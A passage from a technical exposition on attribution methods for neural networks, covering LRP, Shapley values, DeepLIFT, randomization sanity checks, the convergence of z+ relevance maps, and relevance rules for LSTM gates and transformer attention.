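The first version gives half the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. The second describes the model correctly but requires evaluating it at $(1, -1)$, an input that never occurs. Training doesn't constrain a network's behavior on such inputs, so it can be arbitrary. LIME has the same problem when it grays out half of an image. Mumuni and Mumuni note that correlated features make even a linear model hard to interpret, because its coefficients no longer adequately describe each feature's contribution.

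LRP runs the network only on the real input, so it avoids these queries. But its root points are also hypothetical. The method chooses them neuron by neuron, so there may be no input that produces the corresponding activations.

LIME also assumes that the model is approximately linear near the input. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes this kind of surrogate as informative in a small vicinity of the prediction. But for an image with a hundred superpixels, most of LIME's samples have about half the image masked, which puts them far from the input. The assumption resembles the one behind the constant factor, since both treat a curved or kinked function as straight over a considerable distance. LIME's error is easier to check, because the samples used to fit the surrogate also show how badly it fits, as with the misses of 0.25 on the two-input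 network.

### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

Given an output for every set of present features, the Shapley axioms allow only one attribution. Deep Taylor decomposition has no such uniqueness theorem, and its conservation and positivity conditions allow infinitely many attributions.

The theorem does not specify those outputs, however. In the two-input network, these three baselines all have an output of 0, so the scores for $(2, 1)$ must sum to 2 in each case:

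| Baseline | Shapley value of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Each row is the unique solution for its baseline. A user can shift all the credit from one feature to the other by changing the baseline, much as with root points. But a baseline is a single input that a reader can inspect and dispute, whereas deep Taylor decomposition has a root point for every neuron, and users rarely compute any of them.

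The scores also depend on whether the output being explained is a probability or a logit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a model that adds two inputs and converts the sum to a probability. With a zero baseline, an input of 50 on its own receives a score of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, each receives only 0.25, because the probability cannot rise above 1. Explaining the logit avoids this, but the theorem applies equally to both outputs.

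The theorem also does not cover Kernel SHAP's estimates, which can violate the axioms, and it does not show that fair division is the right standard for explaining a network.

### DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), introduced in the same paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, is a backward method with an explicit baseline called the reference. It first runs the network on the reference input and stores every activation. The backward pass then explains the difference between the actual and the reference output. Every neuron's reference therefore comes from one real run of the network, whereas deep Taylor decomposition chooses its roots separately.

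For a linear layer, each input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference. For a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of two differences:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in the neuron's sum and $\Delta y$ is the change in its activation. Multiplying these ratios and the weights along each path, as in the chain rule, gives scores that sum exactly to the difference in output.

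The rescale rule corrects some failures of the gradient. A neuron with a bias of −10 computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 12$, gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 12, even though the output is 2. With a zero reference, the rescale rule gives 2. The rule also handles saturation. If an output rises with $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at $(1, 1)$ is zero, and removing either input alone has no effect. The rescale rule gives each input 0.5, which is also its Shapley value.

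*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, describes DeepLIFT's scores as Shapley values of a linearized version of the network. The linearization can miss interactions between features. In the two-input network with a zero reference, both hidden neurons have a ratio of 1, so DeepLIFT's rescale rule gives $(0, 2)$ instead of the exact Shapley values $(0.5, 1.5)$. The rescale rule gives the same scores as LRP-0 in any ReLU network without biases when the reference is zero.

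According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), DeepLIFT's scores add up correctly and give missing features no credit, which are two of the three properties that Lundberg and Lee require. Since its scores can differ from Shapley values, DeepLIFT must violate the third, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much in every combination.

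Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over many references. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), the averaged scores sum to the difference between the output and its average over the references, and they approximate Shapley values. Averaging makes the explanation less dependent on one baseline but does not correct the linearization. With $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ as references, Deep SHAP gives $(0, 2)$ for the two-input network, while the exact average is $(0.25, 1.75)$.

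Shrikumar and colleagues' other rule, RevealCancel, addresses the interactions directly. It groups a neuron's positive and negative contributions and calculates Shapley values for the two groups. In the subtracting neuron, the positive group is 2 and the negative group is −1. The positive group contributes 2 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, for an average of 1.5, and the negative group averages −0.5. Subtracting these from the adding neuron's contributions of 2 and 1 gives $(0.5, 1.5)$, which are the exact Shapley values because each group in the subtracting neuron contains only one input. In larger networks, the rule is again an approximation.

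Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 20% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. RevealCancel identified which pixels to erase better than the rescale rule, gradient times input and other backward methods. They also simulated DNA sequences with two kinds of planted motif (short patterns that proteins bind to) and trained a network to detect when both were present. The rescale rule and gradient times input sometimes missed one of the motifs, while using RevealCancel in every layer produced noise. Like LRP, DeepLIFT worked best in this experiment with different rules in different layers: RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and the rescale rule in the convolutional layers.

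DeepLIFT also differs from most LRP variants in that its explanations depend on the parameters of the later layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested a range of modified backward methods, including PatternAttribution, and found this dependence only in DeepLIFT.

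## Whether a relevance map reflects the upper layers

A classifier's last layer computes every logit from the same activations, so only its weights distinguish "cat" from "dog". If a relevance map stays the same when someone randomizes those weights or starts the backward pass from a different class, it cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. It may still show which parts of the image activate the network in general. Several popular LRP rules produce such maps.

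### The randomization test

The model randomization test described earlier comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorized labels that have nothing to do with the images, so an explanation of what it learned should look different from one for a network trained on the correct labels.

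"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. Randomizing the layers of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, from the top down changed the gradient substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, showed no change. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had exaggerated this result, but the Guided Backpropagation map also stayed the same in their own test when they randomized the last layer.

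For gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. Multiplying by the pixel values keeps the picture visible whatever the gradient is. On a handwritten digit, for example, a background pixel with value zero scores zero under any weights. After randomization, the outline of a bird was still recognizable in the map, and the absolute scores still correlated in rank with the original ones. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it passes the test only if the comparison keeps the signs.

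Adebayo and colleagues did not test the z+ and alpha-beta rules. Sixt and colleagues did, and found a different reason for failure.

### Why the z+ rule gives every class nearly the same map

Under the z+ rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in nonnegative proportions that sum to 1 when there are no biases. If each neuron's proportions form one column of a matrix, the backward pass through a layer multiplies the relevance vector by that matrix, and the pass through several layers multiplies it by the product of their matrices.

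Consider a network with two neurons in every layer and, for simplicity, the same matrix each time:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The neuron for class A sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The neuron for class B sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. To explain either class, the pass starts with one unit of relevance on that class's neuron.

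| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Gap between the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and both classes approach (0.571, 0.429). After 13 layers, the number of convolutional layers in VGG-16, the gap would be less than one part in a million. Randomizing the last layer has equally little effect, because it changes only the relevance that enters the layers below. A different logit can still change the total relevance, but heatmaps are usually rescaled to a fixed range of colors, which hides the total.

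A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single vector. The product of the three matrices above is already close to rank 1. Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The product converges because each layer narrows the range of possible maps. After one layer, every map is a mixture of $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$ and so lies between them, and the next layer produces mixtures of these mixtures.

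The condition about orthogonal columns matters for image networks because neurons in distant parts of a convolutional layer receive input from separate patches of the image. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if their neurons share no inputs, in which case the neurons' relevance does not mix. Convergence is therefore local at first and becomes global only as the patches begin to overlap.

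The theorem gives no convergence rate for the product. In a simulation using random non-negative matrices with VGG-16's layer sizes, the product's columns became identical to within floating-point precision after seven multiplications. The simulation left out the spatial extent of the convolutions, so it shows how fast relevance mixes among the channels at one location, not across the image.

Negative messages can prevent convergence. The columns $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ also sum to 1, but they make the gap between the classes grow by a factor of 1.3 per layer. The drawback is the large, partly canceling messages that the z+ rule avoids.

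### Measurements on three image networks

Sixt and colleagues checked the prediction on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. They used 200 validation images. They randomized the weights from the top down and also ran a random-logit test, which leaves the network unchanged and compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class.

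A measure called cosine similarity convergence replaces the relevance in an upper layer with two random vectors, propagates both downward and computes the cosine of the angle between the results. A cosine of 1 means that the starting vector no longer affects the direction of the result. In the two-neuron example, the cosine between the relevance vectors for the two classes rises from 0 to 0.84 after one layer and to 0.999 after three.

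| Method | Does the theorem apply? | Measured convergence |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule, including deep Taylor decomposition | Yes | Among the fastest; median cosine above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | No | Cosine of at least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$ | No | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | No | Slower, but at least 0.99 |
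| LRP-0 | No | None |
| DeepLIFT | No | None |
| DeepLIFT without exchange between signs | Yes | Among the fastest |

The other two tests divided the methods in the same way. In the random-logit test, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. On VGG-16, z+ produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

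With the alpha-beta rule, the maps still converged at the most common setting, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, so having some negative messages is not enough to prevent convergence. At $\alpha = 5$, the maps converged less on VGG-16 but were noisier.

DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that signs are the cause. It keeps separate totals of positive and negative relevance, but a negative weight can convert one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this conversion, DeepLIFT converged too.

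LRP-0 does not converge in this way because, like ordinary backpropagation, it keeps the sign of every weight. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have no backward pass that could converge. They compute their scores from the network's output, so changing the last layer directly affects them.

Researchers may have overlooked the problem because most images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show a single object, so a map that highlights whatever object is present looks correct. Pascal VOC images often show several kinds of object, and there Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that a uniform alpha-beta rule highlighted all of them. Sixt and colleagues add that the problem may not matter in every application. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features can be predictive, and the images contain little evidence for a competing class.

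Results on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about pictures of geometric shapes, seemed to contradict these findings. The rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ highlighted the correct objects particularly well, and Arras and colleagues, who built the benchmark, suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to a similar accuracy and computed maps for 1,000 cases. The maps looked the same whether they explained the correct answer or a wrong one, but they changed when the question changed.

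The network attaches the question to every pair of image locations before its upper layers process them, so a new question changes the activations through which the relevance passes. The map can therefore highlight the right object without depending on the answer. If someone retrained the final layers to output "cube" instead of "sphere", the map would not show the difference.

### What composites repair

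Sixt and colleagues also tested composites that use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. When they randomized the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed mostly in how strongly each area was colored. The fine structure within an area stayed the same, because convergence began as soon as the relevance reached the convolutional layers.

Suppose that LRP-0 assigns 1.2 units of relevance to the left half of a photograph and −0.2 to the right half when explaining "cat", and the reverse when explaining "dog". Within each half, suppose the z+ layers have converged and divide the relevance they receive in the ratio 4 to 3, as in the two-neuron example. The two maps clearly distinguish the cat from the dog, but the ratio within each half is the same for both classes. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 locations, as in an example from Sixt and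 Landgraf, the upper layers can only rescale the map on an 8 × 8 grid. Such a composite can show where the evidence for "cat" lies, but it cannot reliably show whether the network used the ears or the whiskers.

The repair works less well on ResNet-50, where the same composites did not prevent global convergence. This network has only one fully connected layer, and the pooling below it weights every location equally. The upper convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance from the whole image.

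Contrastive methods subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. In the two-neuron example, subtracting class B from class A after three layers leaves $(0.027, -0.027)$, and the opposite subtraction reverses the signs. The result depends on the class, but it is small and shrinks with every layer, and rescaling the heatmap only makes it look larger. Sixt and colleagues concluded that contrastive versions improve sensitivity to the class but do not remove the convergence.

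These results do not automatically extend to the composite that Montavon and colleagues recommend. Its epsilon and gamma rules keep negative messages, so the theorem does not apply. But the alpha-beta results show that keeping negative messages does not guarantee that a map reflects the upper layers, so this has to be measured for each network.

### The reply from Binder and colleagues

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, defended the methods that had failed the randomization test. They first blurred the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the effect on the predictions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Blurring the patches chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the prediction much more than blurring those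 chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input). The randomization test ranked the methods in roughly the opposite order.

One reason is that noise improves the randomization score. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose that both maps have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so the factor is about 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each map leaves the covariance unchanged and doubles the denominator, which lowers the factor to about 0.25. The explanation now appears more sensitive to the network's weights, although only its noise has increased. Binder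 and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and squared error. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test favors them.

Another reason is that random upper layers preserve much of what the lower layers computed. Consider a neuron with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, directly above the last trained layer. Suppose that $n_L$ of its inputs have large activations, at least $K$ times those of the other $n_S$ inputs. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

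$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}} \right)$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. Regions that strongly excited the trained layers will therefore probably also dominate the output of the random layers, and a faithful map should continue to highlight them. The result covers a single neuron, but Binder and colleagues saw the same pattern in VGG-16 after randomizing everything above layer 12. The outline of a fish and a person's face remained relevant, while a lake and a lawn remained irrelevant. The upper layers cannot respond to the surface of a lake if the lower layers do not pass on a signal from it.

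Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomized one of the upper convolutional layers of ResNet-34, the new logits were strongly correlated with the original ones. The relevance map also barely changed, which was correct because the network's behavior had barely changed.

These arguments are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM after randomization, but they do not refute the convergence result. Noise can lower the gradient's similarity score, but it cannot raise the z+ rule's score to nearly 1. Preserved activations justify some similarity between maps, and strongly excited regions may well support several classes. But the random-logit test leaves the network's weights unchanged, and the maps for two classes still barely differ even though their logits depend on different weights.

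The two papers also focus on different rules. The VGG-16 example from Binder and colleagues uses a composite of LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and a gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ falling from 1 to 0.01. Sixt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this composite because it requires non-negative matrices throughout. The reply therefore supports a carefully chosen composite much more strongly than the use of the z+ rule in every layer.

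Maps that are insensitive to class could also produce the occlusion results. In a photograph with one main object, covering the regions that excite the network most will lower the correct class's score, even if the map would be the same for any other class. A stricter test would use photographs containing objects from two classes and check whether deleting the pixels relevant to one class lowers that class's logit more than the other's. The grid of four photographs that Rao and colleagues used, described earlier, comes closer to this than a deletion test on ordinary ImageNet images.

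Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They recommend using the similarity score only to test whether randomization has any effect, not to choose between methods that pass.

### Revised tests and newer results

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of tasks confounded the results of the original experiments, so a method may have failed because of the task and not because it ignored the model.

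Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two new versions of the test. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test") reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT avoids comparing maps altogether. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

$$\frac{\text{complexity with random weights} - \text{complexity with trained weights}}{\text{complexity with trained weights}}$$

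A high positive value is good, because a random network should produce a more disordered explanation than a trained one. Hedström and colleagues reported that both versions made the test more reliable.

However, a method could pass Efficient MPRT even if its maps do not depend on the last layer, because the test also randomizes the lower layers, which changes even a fully converged z+ map. The random-logit test checks more directly whether a map reflects the upper layers. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite-image classifiers, uses both tests.

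Recent results also show how much the conclusion depends on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of LRP that works on a network rewritten as the difference of two convex functions. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the rank correlation with the original map was about 1.00 and the similarity of edge directions was about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. A reader who looked only at SSIM might conclude that the variant responds to the upper layers, although the order of the pixels had hardly changed.

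The opposite error occurred with cosine similarity in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents an image transformer with a built-in heatmap. After full randomization, the cosine between the old and new heatmaps was still 0.963, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would produce. Two smooth, non-negative maps can have a high cosine even if they highlight different places. This is a reason to be cautious about cosines near 0.96, but less so about the values above 0.999999 that Sixt and colleagues measured for the z+ rule.

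*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes relevance takes through the network as well as the final maps. It treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the output to the input. The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. In the two-neuron example, the distance between the classes is 1 because their paths start at different neurons, but the paths reach the first input with almost the same probability, 58.3% for class A and 55.6% for class B.

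Real networks behaved similarly. The distance between paths rose sharply as soon as the top layer was randomized, then leveled off near the value for a fully random network. The maps changed less. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ retained a rank correlation of 0.454 after full randomization, the highest of the methods tested. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule retained a correlation of 0.341.

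The backward pass therefore uses the upper layers, but much of their effect disappears when the paths are added up at each pixel. The paper accepts that the maps still fail the test. A heatmap shows only where the paths end, so its readers can't use the information about the upper layers unless the explanation also reports the paths themselves.

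## Propagation rules for recurrent networks and transformers

The LRP rules described so far divide a neuron's relevance among the terms of a weighted sum, using weights that stay fixed after training. Networks for text, and many recent image networks, also contain three operations that do not have this form:

- Products of two activations, $z = ab$: neither factor is a fixed weight. Gradient times input gives each factor the full value $ab$, so the scores sum to twice the output.
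- Softmax: this function turns $N$ numbers into $N$ positive weights that sum to 1, $s_i = e^{x_i} / \sum_k e^{x_k}$. Every output depends on every input. When all the inputs are zero, each output is still $1/N$, so part of the output belongs to no input.
- Layer normalization: this operation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the whole vector leaves the result unchanged, so the scores from gradient times input sum to practically zero.

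### Gates in recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a stored vector at each step. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), gates control these updates. A gate is a neuron whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another activation, called the signal. The closer the output is to 1, the more of the signal passes through.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule for the product $z_j = z_g z_s$ of a gate and a signal:

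$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

When a recurrent network multiplies a signal by a gate, "Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis" assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that the gate has already affected the size of the product and therefore its share of the relevance. Suppose that a neuron with a relevance of 2.2 adds two such products, $0.9 \cdot 2$ and $0.1 \cdot 4$, where the first factor is the gate. The products receive relevances of 1.8 and 0.4, which pass entirely to their signals. The second signal is twice as large as the first but receives less than a quarter as much relevance, because its gate was nearly closed.

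This conserves relevance but assigns none to whatever opened or closed the gate. A word that affected the prediction only by closing a gate would score zero.

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describes a rival rule that divides relevance in proportion to the two activations, giving the gate $z_g / (z_g + z_s)$ of the total. The rule adds two numbers that the network multiplies, and their sum can be close to zero. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.4, the gate receives 5 times the product's relevance and the signal −4 times.

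Arras and colleagues compared the signal-takes-all rule with sensitivity analysis on a bidirectional LSTM that classified sentences from movie reviews into five levels of sentiment. Across 2,210 test sentences, the ten highest-scoring words for "very positive" under LRP included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall" and "screen". The top ten under sensitivity analysis included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", because squaring the gradient removes the difference between evidence for and against a class.

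The scores for negation also depended on context. In explanations of the class "very negative", the "n't" in "don't waste your money" counted against the class, while the "n't" before "funny" counted in its favor. Negating words can receive relevance even though the gates receive none, because every word also contributes to the signals.

### An attention head

Transformers replace the step-by-step updates with attention, which combines information from all the tokens directly. A token is a word, part of a word or a patch of an image. An attention head computes three vectors from each token, called the query, the key and the value. For tokens $i$ and $j$, it then computes

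$$Z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{Z_{ij'}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The numbers $Z_{ij}$ are the attention scores, and softmax turns them into the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The output $o_i$ is a weighted sum of the values, but the weights depend on the input. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel and follows them with a small feed-forward network. It also contains skip connections and layer normalization.

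Suppose a head combines two tokens with attention weights 0.8 and 0.2 and values 1 and −1. Its output is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which we take as its relevance. The first weight is four times the second, so the attention scores must differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. We set them to 1.39 and 0.

Gradient times input assigns 0.8 and −0.2 to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights, so the product of weights and values doubles the total relevance from 0.6 to 1.2. Softmax passes 0.44 to the attention scores, and the product of queries and keys doubles that to 0.89. The head therefore receives a relevance of 0.6 but passes down 1.49, with 0.6 going to the values and 0.89 to the queries and keys.

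### Holding attention and normalization constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified attention heads and layer normalization as the two places where gradient times input breaks conservation. In a head, the error depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors. In layer normalization, the fraction of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon}$$

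where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should have equaled.

Their solution is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the basic LRP rule applies:

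$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_{j'} A_{ij'}\, v_{j'}}\, R(o_i)$$

In the example head, the values receive relevance of 0.8 and −0.2, which sum to the output, and the attention scores receive none. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that this is the same rule as for LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal.

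Layer normalization maps the vector $(3, 1)$, which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, to $(1, -1)$. With the standard deviation held constant, the first output is $0.5 \cdot 3 - 0.5 \cdot 1$, so the two inputs receive relevance 1.5 and −0.5. Gradient times input would give both inputs zero, because the first output stays at 1 as long as the first entry is larger than the second.

Programmers can get the same scores without coding these rules by detaching the attention weights and the standard deviation, then computing gradient times input. The "detach" command in deep learning software excludes a quantity from the gradient. Ali and colleagues used ordinary gradient times input for all other layers. Later implementations also pass relevance unchanged through the activation functions of the feed-forward networks.

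With both changes, the scores summed to nearly the output. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to biases. They also tested each change separately by starting from a blank sentence and restoring tokens in order of relevance. On movie reviews, the area under the curve of the correct class's probability was 0.847 for gradient times input. It rose to 0.855 with the attention rule, 0.907 with the normalization rule and 0.908 with both, so normalization was by far the larger problem on this dataset.

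Treating attention weights as constants leaves queries and keys with no relevance, so the explanation shows which values the head combined but not why those values received high weights. A token that matters only because it directs attention to another token receives no relevance through that head.

### Splitting relevance between both factors

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) also passes relevance to the attention weights, and from there to the queries and keys. Each factor in a product of $N$ factors receives $1/N$ of the relevance. The paper derives this rule from a Taylor expansion and from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. All factors contribute equally because the product is zero unless every factor is present.

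The output of a head is a sum of products, so AttnLRP first divides relevance among the terms of the sum with the epsilon rule and then halves each share. With $p$ for the entries of the value vectors:

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij} V_{jp}}{2\, O_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij} V_{jp}}{2\, O_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{ip})$$

Without the factor of 2, the relevance would double at every such product, as it did in some earlier adaptations of LRP. The same rule later divides the relevance of the attention scores between queries and keys.

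For softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion around the actual attention scores:

$$R(Z_{ij}) = Z_{ij} \Big( R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij} \sum_{j'} R(A_{ij'}) \Big)$$

This expansion is not taken at a root point, so a constant term remains and absorbs part of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because softmax outputs $1/N$ even when its inputs are zero. Arras and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison that the rule is equivalent to gradient times input for this one layer.

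In the example head, the values receive 0.4 and −0.1. The attention weights receive the same amounts, so a total of 0.3 goes to the softmax. The first attention score receives $1.39 \cdot (0.4 - 0.8 \cdot 0.3) \approx 0.22$, and the second receives zero because its value is zero. The constant term absorbs the other 0.08.

| Treatment | Values | Both attention scores together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
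| Gradient times input | 0.8, −0.2 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.8, −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| AttnLRP | 0.4, −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

More relevance is lost as attention becomes more concentrated. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the softmax would receive relevance of 0.49 and pass on only about 0.05, because its gradient is close to zero. The values still receive their half. The softmax at a classifier's output has no such second path, which is one reason to start the backward pass from the logit rather than the probability.

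The way the rule divides relevance between the attention scores is also partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but changes the assigned relevance from 0.22 and 0 to 1.82 and −1.60.

Other researchers had tried to conserve relevance strictly, either by sharing the constant term equally among the attention scores or by passing each weight's relevance to its own score. Both methods can assign relevance to an attention score of zero. In the example head, the second method would give −0.1 to the score that is zero, and the next rule would divide by that score. Achtibat and colleagues tried both methods on the language model Llama 2 7B, using a question about Mount Everest. The relevance scores reached $10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP or constant attention weights, all relevance scores lay between −4 and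 4. It is reasonable to lose some relevance in the softmax to avoid this instability.

For layer normalization, AttnLRP in effect uses the same rule as Ali and colleagues but derives it from a Taylor expansion around zero. This derivation gives the rule little support. The slope of the normalization at zero is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or 1,000 when $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, whereas normalization multiplies a vector with a standard deviation of 1 by about 1. This large error doesn't affect the scores, but only because each output has a single input with a nonzero slope at zero, and that input receives all the relevance whatever the slope is. AttnLRP also expands softmax around the actual input rather than around zero. Sixt and Landgraf criticized deep Taylor decomposition for allowing this freedom in choosing reference points.

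### Where the choice of rule matters

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two approaches by deleting tokens or image patches, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. The score is the area between the two resulting curves, and larger is better. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles with Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and treating attention weights as constant scored 7.85.

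On the image transformer ViT-B/16, the difference was much smaller, 6.19 compared with 6.06, when both versions used the gamma rule in ordinary linear layers. With the epsilon rule in those layers, constant attention weights scored only 2.53, so the rule for linear layers mattered far more than the rule for attention. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering, which they observed in image transformers but not in language models. They also recommend skipping the softmax in image transformers when speed matters. The value of $\gamma$ needs tuning for each model and dataset.

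The attention rules made the largest difference on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer. A softmax sets how much each expert contributes, so the model also has products and softmax functions outside its attention heads. On questions about a passage of text, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for LRP with constant weights and 56% for plain gradient times input. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no experts, AttnLRP scored 94% and LRP with constant weights scored 91%.

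Neither AttnLRP nor treating attention weights as constants works best on every language model. In a 2025 study, Arras and colleagues tested whether each method assigns relevance to the subject that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3.2, while treating attention weights as constants did better on GPT-2. The researchers could not explain the difference, since the models are built from similar components.

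### Comparison with removing one token at a time

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* argues that AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax both cause errors. It uses leave-one-out, which occludes one token or pixel at a time, as the standard of comparison.

The equal split depends on the order in which a network multiplies. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

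| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley values, either order | 8 | 8 | 8 |

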